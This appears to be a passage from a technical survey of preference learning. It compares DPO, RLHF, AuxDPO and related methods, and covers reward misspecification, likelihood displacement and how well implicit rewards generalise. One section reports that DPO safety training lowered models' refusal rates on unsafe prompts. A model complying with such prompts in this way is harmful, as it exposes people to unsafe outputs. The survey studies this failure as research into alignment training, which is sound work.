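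With equal counts, DPO makes B the most likely answer, but still less likely than it should be. With the skewed counts, it makes B the least likely answer and ends with a lower expected reward than the reference model. The labels are accurate, since raters prefer A to C 73% of the time. But this policy can favour A over C only by raising θ, which makes B less likely. If θ controlled length, and A were long, C medium and B short, comparisons of A with C would train the model to write longer answers and avoid B, the best one.

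DPO's policy earns less expected reward than the reference model once A–C comparisons outnumber each of the other two kinds by about 3.6 to 1. At that ratio θ is zero, and above it θ is positive, which always lowers expected reward below the reference model's. A small β makes the result more extreme, because the counts fix the product βθ. At β = 0.1, the skewed counts give θ = 4.0, so the policy answers A 98% of the time and B 0.03% of the time. The best one-parameter policy at that β answers B almost always. The reversal also occurs with IPO, despite its finite minimum, which is at θ = 0.10 with the skewed counts and β = 1.

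The skew matters more here than the missing parameters. If developers sampled both responses independently from the uniform reference model, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would move in the right direction. The same is true for other reference models sampled this way when reward differences are small and β is large. The logistic function is then nearly linear, so DPO becomes a least-squares fit weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which gives the same first step as RLHF. With the example's rewards divided by ten, DPO with equal counts gives θ = −0.050, and the best one-parameter policy has θ = −0.053. But preference datasets often contain responses from other models, so their counts need not follow the reference model's probabilities.

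### AuxDPO

To reduce the dependence on counts, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the data a trainable offset δ and uses the loss

−log σ( β · margin + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l) ).

Free offsets could explain every label and leave the policy nothing to learn. They therefore have to satisfy

average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses = 0.

To first order, RLHF on a reward with this property does not change any parameter. The offsets can fit the part of the true reward that the policy cannot use, while the parameters fit the rest.

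In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same offset. With θ = −0.5, an offset of 1.5 for A and B, and no offset for C, the model reproduces all three reward differences exactly, so the counts no longer matter. This gives B a probability of 0.51, an expected reward of 1.20 and an RLHF objective of 1.12. That is far better than DPO's result with skewed counts but only slightly better than its result with equal counts. θ is also only half the best value of −1.00, because the constraint uses gradients at the reference model and is accurate only for small changes from that model. The guarantee therefore requires a sufficiently large β. At β = 10, AuxDPO's θ of −0.050 is close to the best value of −0.053.

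For large models, the implementation replaces the exact constraint with a penalty calculated on each batch. This treats the responses in the dataset as samples from the reference model, which they often are not. AuxDPO also needs more memory than DPO. When Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, while DPO used at most about 29 GiB on any of them.

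They compared the methods on RewardBench 2, a set of preference tests, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. To make preference data from MMLU-Pro, they paired the correct answer with an incorrect one. They trained the models on either 80% of the benchmark itself or UltraFeedback. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's generated answers on MMLU-Pro, in percent. DPOP is DPO with an added penalty for making the preferred response less likely.

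| Method | After training on UltraFeedback | After training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO also ranked preferred responses above rejected ones more often than DPO did in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two training sets. For Qwen3 0.6B trained on UltraFeedback, DPO reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO increased it by 18%.

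These are large gains, but misspecification may not explain all of them. IPO and DPOP also beat DPO in the table, although neither lets the model express more rewards. AuxDPO's offsets may help for a different reason, such as absorbing noisy labels that the policy would otherwise fit. The experiments measured accuracy, not the RLHF objective, and included no RLHF run, so they don't show whether AuxDPO moved the models closer to RLHF's optimum.

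### When the reward model is limited too

The example assumes that RLHF's reward model can represent all three rewards, although the policy has only one parameter. If the reward model could represent only scores of φ, −φ and 0, it would fit φ = 0.40 to the skewed data. Reinforcement learning would then produce the same bad policy as DPO.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out whether RLHF or DPO produces the better policy when the reward model or the policy model is too limited. All three researchers who earlier proved convergence for tabular policies worked on the paper. The analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and scores each policy by its RLHF objective under the true reward.

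| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the target | Both methods reach the target | DPO reaches the target, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot express the target | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

When both models are too limited but can express exactly the same rewards, DPO and RLHF perform equally well. Each method's policy maximises the KL-regularised objective for the reward that method learned, which is implicit in DPO and an explicit model in RLHF. Any difference in performance therefore comes from the quality of the learned rewards.

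To prove that DPO can be strictly worse than RLHF, Shi and colleagues use two equally good responses and a bad one. A special case of their construction has the same one-parameter policy as before, with rewards of r for A and B and 0 for C. Raters are indifferent between A and B and prefer each to C equally strongly. Any change in θ makes one good response more likely and the other less likely, so the DPO loss is lowest at θ = 0 for every r and β, and the policy stays at the reference model. RLHF can reduce the probability of C by moving θ far from 0 in either direction. With β = 1 and r = 5, it makes one good response about 99% likely and raises the objective from 3.33 to 3.91.

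This gap exists only when r is more than three times β. Below that ratio, the KL penalty outweighs the benefit, so RLHF also stays at the reference model. Above it, resampling may not help DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that a gap can remain even when DPO trains on fresh pairs from a sampler designed to approximate the RLHF objective.

DPO can also do better than RLHF on the same three responses. If the policy is tabular but the reward model has the one-parameter form, the reward model learns to score every response zero, so RLHF stays at the reference model, while DPO finds the target. This case has some practical relevance because developers often use a reward model smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy for InstructGPT.

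But a smaller reward model is not necessarily the weaker one, since the policy has a harder function to learn. A reward model judges a finished response, while a policy chooses one token at a time. The target multiplies the reference model's probability of each next token by e^(q/β). For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token it is

q(token) = β · log [ average of e^(q(next token)/β) over the reference model's next tokens ].

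So at every step the policy has to reflect how well the reference model's possible continuations would score. This can make the rule for choosing the first word complicated even when the rule for judging complete answers is simple.

### Sparse rewards and sample size

This difference can also increase the amount of data DPO needs, even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which d features describe the first token but only k of them affect the reward. A reward model can use this sparsity. The DPO policy also has to account for the second token when it chooses the first, which generally requires non-zero weights on many more features.

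With n labelled pairs, a reward model that searches for the best k features has a mean squared error in reward differences of at most order k · log(d) / n. For DPO, no estimator can do better than order d / n. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features can be enough for an effective reward model. If d is 4,096 and k is 5% of d, k · log(d) is about 0.4 times d, so ignoring constants, RLHF would need a bit less than half as many pairs as DPO.

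The proof relies on a search over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For an efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order √(k · log(d) / n). That bound is smaller than d / n only when n is below roughly d² / (k · log d), while their lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least about d². These ranges don't overlap, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method. It also assumes that the weights for the second token are known, and it doesn't directly extend to longer responses.

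Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, either with DPO or as an explicit reward model. The explicit reward model learned preferences better, especially when data were scarce. This fits the theory, but they did not test whether sparsity was the cause.

### Whether large models are expressive enough

One reply to Gopalan and colleagues is that a one-parameter policy is weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters. DPO usually keeps the model fairly close to the reference model, where margins change almost linearly with the parameters. If the gradient vectors of the training pairs are linearly independent, the model can fit any margin for each pair without affecting the others, so the counts stop mattering. Independence is plausible because datasets typically contain far fewer pairs than a model has parameters,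 as Gopalan and colleagues point out. The DPO models in the GPT-2 experiment also reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs.

However, fitting the training pairs is much easier than expressing the reward of every possible response. In a 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan stresses that a reward function has to score any response to any prompt, while the implicit reward of a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters can vary only as far as those parameters allow. Such a model therefore cannot express some reward functions, but human preferences may well follow a regular pattern that a large network can approximate.

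Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reply a theoretical basis. They bound the gap between the lowest DPO loss a neural network can reach and the lowest possible loss. One part of the bound comes from the network's limited size and vanishes as the network grows, if the reward is a reasonably smooth function of its inputs. Another part comes from preferences that violate Bradley–Terry, and a larger network does not reduce it.

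The guaranteed improvement with network size is extremely slow when the input has many dimensions. For m input dimensions, the part of the bound due to network size shrinks at best like (depth × width)^(−4/m). With 100 dimensions, depth times width would have to grow about 34 million times to halve it. This is the worst case, so a real network may do much better. A bigger limitation is that Wills and colleagues study a policy that multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(score/β) and normalises over all responses. A language model has no such score network and has to produce the same distribution token by token, which Shi and colleagues consider difficult.

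Experiments that limit which parameters are trained offer more direct evidence. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable parameters from 25% to 100%, and also trained only the last block of the network or a small LoRA adapter inside it. Accuracy generally rose as more parameters were trained, but the gains shrank above 75%. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was pronounced in the most restricted settings. This suggests that limited expressiveness hurts small adapters and matters less for full fine-tuning. But AuxDPO still did better than DPO when all parameters were trainable, so either the full models were also too limited or the offsets helped in some other way.

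In a separate experiment with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues used another model's scores as the true reward and compared RLHF with online DPO. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's blocks and gave RLHF the true reward, while online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but gave RLHF a restricted reward model. Both results match the theory. However, RLHF also clearly did better with a fully trainable policy when they scaled up the reward. They attribute this to online DPO's loss becoming a worse approximation of the RLHF objective. This approximation error, as well as the policy's limited capacity, may therefore have contributed to the result with frozen blocks.

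## Why the preferred response often becomes less likely

During DPO training, preferred responses often lose probability even though the loss falls and the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses from before training to after. The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, but that does not explain why gradient descent would lower both.

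### A single pair with a tabular policy

For a tabular policy, the gradient of log π(y_w|x) is 1 − π(y_w|x) at the preferred response's own logit and −π(y|x) at the logit of every other response y. The gradient for the rejected response has the same form, so the probabilities cancel when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other. A step therefore raises the preferred response's logit by some amount a, lowers the rejected one's by a and leaves all other logits alone. If π_w and π_l are the two responses' probabilities, the log-probabilities change, to first order, by

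- a · (1 − π_w + π_l) for the preferred response
- −a · (1 + π_w − π_l) for the rejected response
- a · (π_l − π_w) for any other response.

The first expression is always positive, so a small step makes the preferred response more likely. A large step does too, because the preferred response's logit rises by a while the logarithm of the normalising sum rises by less than a. For the earlier pair with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 1.18a and the rejected one's falls by 0.82a.

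A preferred response can lose probability even under a tabular policy when the data contain several pairs for the same prompt. In the running example, raters usually prefer A to C, but A's probability correctly falls from 0.333 to 0.245 at the target because B is better than both. If a preferred response loses probability when its pair is the only one in the data, the cause must be shared parameters.

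### The condition for a fall

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the effect of one gradient step for any differentiable policy. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by the learning rate times the pair's weight times

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

For a tabular policy, this expression equals 1 − π_w + π_l. In general, it is negative whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. If the gradients point in the same direction, with length 1 for the preferred response and 2 for the rejected one, the expression is −1 for the preferred response and its counterpart for the rejected response is −2. Both responses become less likely, and the margin grows because the rejected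 response's log-probability falls faster.

When Jian and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model, the expression started positive and later turned negative, and the log-probability of the preferred responses rose slightly before it declined. They also state that the difference in probability between the two responses never shrinks, but this is true only of the difference in log-probability. If the preferred response falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the rejected one from 0.01 to 0.001, the difference in log-probability grows by 1.6 while the difference in probability roughly halves.

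### Similar hidden representations

Gradients overlap partly because of how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token's logit is the dot product of the hidden embedding and that token's own vector, its unembedding. To raise one token's logit relative to another's, training moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their unembeddings, which also shifts the logits of other tokens.

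Suppose a model answers "No" with probability 0.6, "Never" with 0.2 and "Yes" with 0.2, and one shared parameter measures how affirmative the answer is. Raising the parameter by one unit adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from "No" and subtracts 2 from "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raises this parameter, because doing so lowers the logit of "No" less than that of "Never". After one unit, the margin between them has grown by 1, but the probability of "No" has dropped to 0.28 and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.69.

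Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected answers were one token each. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
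|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

Earlier work attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, multi-token responses, interference between training examples or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues observed the drop when training on a single example with one-token responses. It also occurred in base models without supervised fine-tuning and with IPO. They prove that, for single-token responses, the drop is larger when the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens are more aligned. The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembeddings point along the preferred token's unembedding minus the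 dispreferred token's, and these tokens may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

For longer responses, they derive a score from the hidden embeddings, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over each response's tokens. This is the expression of Jian and colleagues with its sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and sets several coefficients to one, so its value depends on how well it predicts real runs.

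A pair's CHES score predicts well whether training will make its preferred response less likely. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a group, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted these changes. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response, because nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products with each other, so the extra embeddings that a longer response adds to H_l raise the score.

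### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a second mechanism in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and they call it the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, the logit of every other token rises in proportion to that token's own current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update pushes down only the last. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The last token lost less than 0.01, so most of the first token's gain of 0.10 came from the second and third tokens, which the update did not target. The effect matters most when the rejected response is unlikely under the model being trained, which is common when another model or a person wrote it.

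In DPO, squeezing occurs only after the two responses diverge. At the first token where they differ, both have the same preceding text, so the terms proportional to probability cancel, as they do in a tabular policy. After that, the model predicts the preferred and rejected tokens in different contexts, and the terms no longer cancel. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the drops in the preferred response's probability in the single-token experiments, which come from the unembeddings, but it can add to displacement in full responses.

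Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and several unrelated texts. Almost all of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability went, they summed the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows that the next-token distributions became much more peaked. The sum is not the log-probability of an answer that the model would write, because the context at each position still comes from the preferred response.

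Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that these responses are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than the standard procedure did, with a 47% win rate against it as judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, the win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes squeezing to an unregulated gradient on rejected responses that are already easy to distinguish, not to a flaw in preference optimisation itself.

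### When the lost probability does harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, such as another good phrasing of the same answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO often improves performance.

Safety training gave a very different result. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pair resembled "No" over "Never". On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.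 Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which mostly paired a refusal with a compliant answer, raised refusal rates instead.

A bad answer can also become more likely alongside the preferred ones. Jian and colleagues asked a model for 11 × 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the answer that had been most likely before training, which was not among the preferred answers.

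*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that displacement causes hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. Preferred and rejected descriptions share many words for objects that are in the image, so lowering the probability of the rejected description can also make those words less likely. The method weakens the push on the rejected response once the pair reaches a target margin. It stopped preferred responses from becoming less likely and generally did better than DPO on tests of hallucination and general ability. It also changes the target margin according to response length, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from preventing displacement.

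### Remedies

The expression ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l suggests that we can keep the preferred response from becoming less likely by pushing its probability up more strongly or by pushing the rejected response's probability down less strongly.

DPO-Positive (DPOP in an earlier table) strengthens the first push. While the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, it multiplies ‖g_w‖² by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient. A supervised retention term adds λ times the negative log-probability of the preferred response to the loss, and its push does not shrink as the pair saturates. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

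Both methods also resist decreases in the preferred response's probability when the target requires them. In the running example, if A were labelled as preferred to C, the DPO-Positive penalty would apply as A's probability fell towards its target. Because these safeguards change the optimum, they do not speed up convergence to the RLHF solution.

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a retention term and a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over each response's tokens. Across eight runs, the difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 7 on average, while the preferred responses' implicit reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05. At least 96% of the difference came from the rejected responses. Measuring the same models at higher numerical precision showed that the preferred responses' implicit reward temporarily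 dipped to −0.17. The retention term probably kept this reward near zero, but the study has no runs without the term for comparison.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) weakens the push on the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks as that response becomes unlikely. The gate also sustains the push on the preferred response for longer. In ordinary DPO, suppressing the rejected response increases the margin, which saturates the loss and weakens the push on both responses. With the gate, that suppression adds less to the margin, so the loss saturates later.

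Mouiche and Bahi's measurements for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF show how large this effect could be. After DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses had fallen by 11.9 nats and those of the rejected ones by 26.4. With β = 0.1, such a pair has 19% of its maximum weight in ordinary DPO. With a gate of 0.44, close to the lowest value possible in one of their two versions, the weight is 51%. The push on the preferred response is then 2.7 times as strong as in ordinary DPO, and the push on the rejected one is slightly stronger. In this case the benefit comes entirely from delayed saturation. They found that gating slowed the decline of the weight in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

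The next table gives their results for Pythia-410M as changes in log-probability (in nats). Cal-DPO adds a term that ties implicit rewards to fixed values, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term by the same amount for all pairs.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
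| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred responses here, though the likelihood of unrelated responses fell less. IPO and Cal-DPO, which both have finite targets, avoided most of the decline without a gate. Much of the displacement in the DPO run may therefore occur because DPO keeps pushing the margin higher.

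SquaredPO changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) replace the implicit reward β · log t with β · log(t)/t, where t is the response's probability relative to the reference model. Multiplying both responses' probabilities by the same factor now changes the loss, and large falls in probability lower the implicit reward much more. A response that drops to a tenth of its reference probability has an implicit reward of −23β instead of −2.3β. A modest fall in the rejected response's probability is therefore enough to separate the two rewards, and a fall in the preferred response's probability sharply increases the loss.

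Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. How often the decline continues under DPO therefore depends on the model and data, but SquaredPO made it much less common in both cases. Pipano and colleagues prove that a loss in this family needs a certain property to resist displacement, but they don't prove that the property is enough, and preferred responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO.

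Weakening the push on rejected responses too much may hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of the pushes on preferred and rejected responses, and found that the push on rejected responses influenced behaviour outside the training distribution later in training. This influence may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

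### A bad minimiser or a by-product

A pessimistic reading is that displacement leads to the bad minimisers of the loss, which put nearly all probability on responses outside the dataset. Pipano and colleagues make this reading precise by showing that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, then at that objective's optimum every response in the dataset falls to at most 37% of its reference probability. But the same loss follows from the ordinary RLHF objective, so the result shows only where training could go.

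Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the fall is to be expected. For any policy π,

average of β · log(π / π_ref) over the reference model's responses = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If the model's outputs then have the same distribution as the preferred responses, the average log-probability of those responses has to fall during DPO, even as the policy moves toward the target. When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, the implicit rewards of both responses fell during DPO if the model had first been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

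The running example supports this argument even when the reference model generates both responses in each pair. Suppose all three pairs are equally common and raters choose according to the true preference probabilities. Moving from the reference model to the target then raises the average log-probability of the preferred responses by 0.10 nats at β = 1, but lowers it by 4.8 nats at β = 0.1. At the smaller β, the target puts almost all its probability on B, but raters still sometimes prefer A or C. The average log-probability of preferred responses can therefore fall at ordinary settings of β even when training converges perfectly.

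However, the identity holds for every policy that differs from the reference model, including the bad minimisers, so it cannot show that a run is approaching the target. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that DPO shifts probability from the data to "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

The refusal experiment is the clearest evidence that displacement can lead away from the target. If every refusal has a higher reward than every compliant answer, the target policy must refuse at least as often as the reference model, because it multiplies the probabilities of refusals by larger factors. Instead, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The single-token runs also support this, since a target that turned "No" into "Yes" would need a much higher reward for "Yes".

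Other runs show that displacement need not hurt at first. After one epoch on TL;DR, the likelihood of many preferred responses had already fallen sharply under DPO, but its summaries still won 51.8% of comparisons with the starting model's, against 50.8% for SquaredPO. With further training, DPO's win rate dropped to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%, hardly better than the starting model.

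Keeping preferred responses likely does not guarantee a good policy either. In Yuan's runs, the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed nearly flat, but accuracy on choosing one of five labels fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, while accuracy on extracting fields from financial filings barely changed. The preference data contained no examples of either task, so the log-probability of preferred responses did not indicate which ability the model would lose.

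## Whether the implicit reward generalises as well as an explicit reward model

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well its policies would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. Researchers have since compared how often DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model score the preferred response higher on pairs outside their training data, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

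A DPO policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also proves, so errors in the implicit reward on this test are also errors in the policy. For example, if the implicit reward of one response is 0.2 too high relative to another's, then at β = 0.1 the policy's odds of writing the first rather than the second are about 7 times too high.

### One network, two scores

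Developers usually build an explicit reward model from a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next token and add a linear head, a vector u that turns the network's hidden representation h of the prompt and the whole response into one number:

explicit reward = u · h(x, y).

The implicit reward keeps the prediction layer and adds up one term per token:

implicit reward = β · sum over tokens of log [ π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ].

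Both rewards can be trained from the same checkpoint, on the same preference pairs and with the same logistic loss. The explicit reward depends on the response's words only through h, while the implicit reward also depends directly on the probability of each word.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit rewards in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both, starting from three instruction-tuned models, on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets. The table shows their accuracies (in percent), averaged over the three training sets.

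| Model | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On familiar data, the explicit reward did better in only 52% of the comparisons. On unfamiliar data it did better in more than 90%, although its average advantage was only about 3 percentage points and its largest was 7. It also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses, to new ones written by Llama 3 models.

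For Gemma-2B, the training data affected whether the implicit or the explicit reward scored higher on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 60.1% and the explicit reward 56.3%. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 63.8% and the explicit reward 69.4%.

Comparisons between publicly released models show larger gaps. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO was right on 55.4% of pairs, while several explicit reward models of similar size scored between 62% and 70%. But these models were trained on different data, so the type of reward may account for only part of the gap.

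### How training on one response changes the reward of another

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to what each reward learns from a single gradient step. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, so that training changes only the linear head or the unembeddings. After a step on a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the explicit reward of some other response y changes in proportion to

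h(y) · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)].

A response gains reward if its hidden representation is more aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Since hidden representations tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response should also gain reward.

For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over all combinations of a token in the new response and a token in the training pair. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden embeddings by a coefficient. For token a in the new response and token b in the preferred response, the coefficient is

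[1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's context) − P(b in a's context) + overlap,

where the overlap is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the products of the two next-token probabilities. Terms for the rejected response have the same form and enter with a minus sign.

The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would be likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Suppose a model answers a prompt with "yes" (probability 0.5), "sure" (0.4) or "no" (0.1), and a step trains it to prefer "yes" to "no". Up to a common factor, the implicit reward changes by +0.6 for "yes", −1.4 for "no" and −0.4 for "sure", even though "sure" means the same as "yes".

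For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward trained this way cannot rank two tokens that never occurred as responses in the training data. Training changes only the unembeddings of tokens that did occur, so the two always have equal rewards and accuracy stays at 50%. The explicit reward eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the maximum-margin direction for the training pairs' representations also separates it correctly.

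In real training, the hidden representations also change, and the earlier experiments on displacement showed that this can strongly affect tokens outside the data. The exact tie therefore results from the simplified setting. Tests where all parameters can change are better evidence.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four models to prefer agreement with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit rewards were both always right on these phrases, even with new prompts. When the answers were reworded, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

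That is far below the theorem's 50%, probably because of the choice of phrases. All the reworded agreements begin with "My", as did half of the rejected responses in training. The reworded disagreements begin with "I", which no training response did. The implicit reward had learned to penalise the first word of the correct answer, so it was clearly relying on surface cues. But a test with so few phrases is weak evidence of how often such cues mislead on ordinary text.

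In a larger test, Razin and colleagues trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback test responses. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Test pairs | UltraFeedback training, explicit | UltraFeedback training, implicit | RewardMATH training, explicit | RewardMATH training, implicit |
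|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The strongest support for the theory comes from the models trained on mathematics. The explicit and implicit rewards both reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on mathematics problems from RewardBench the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward scored close to chance.

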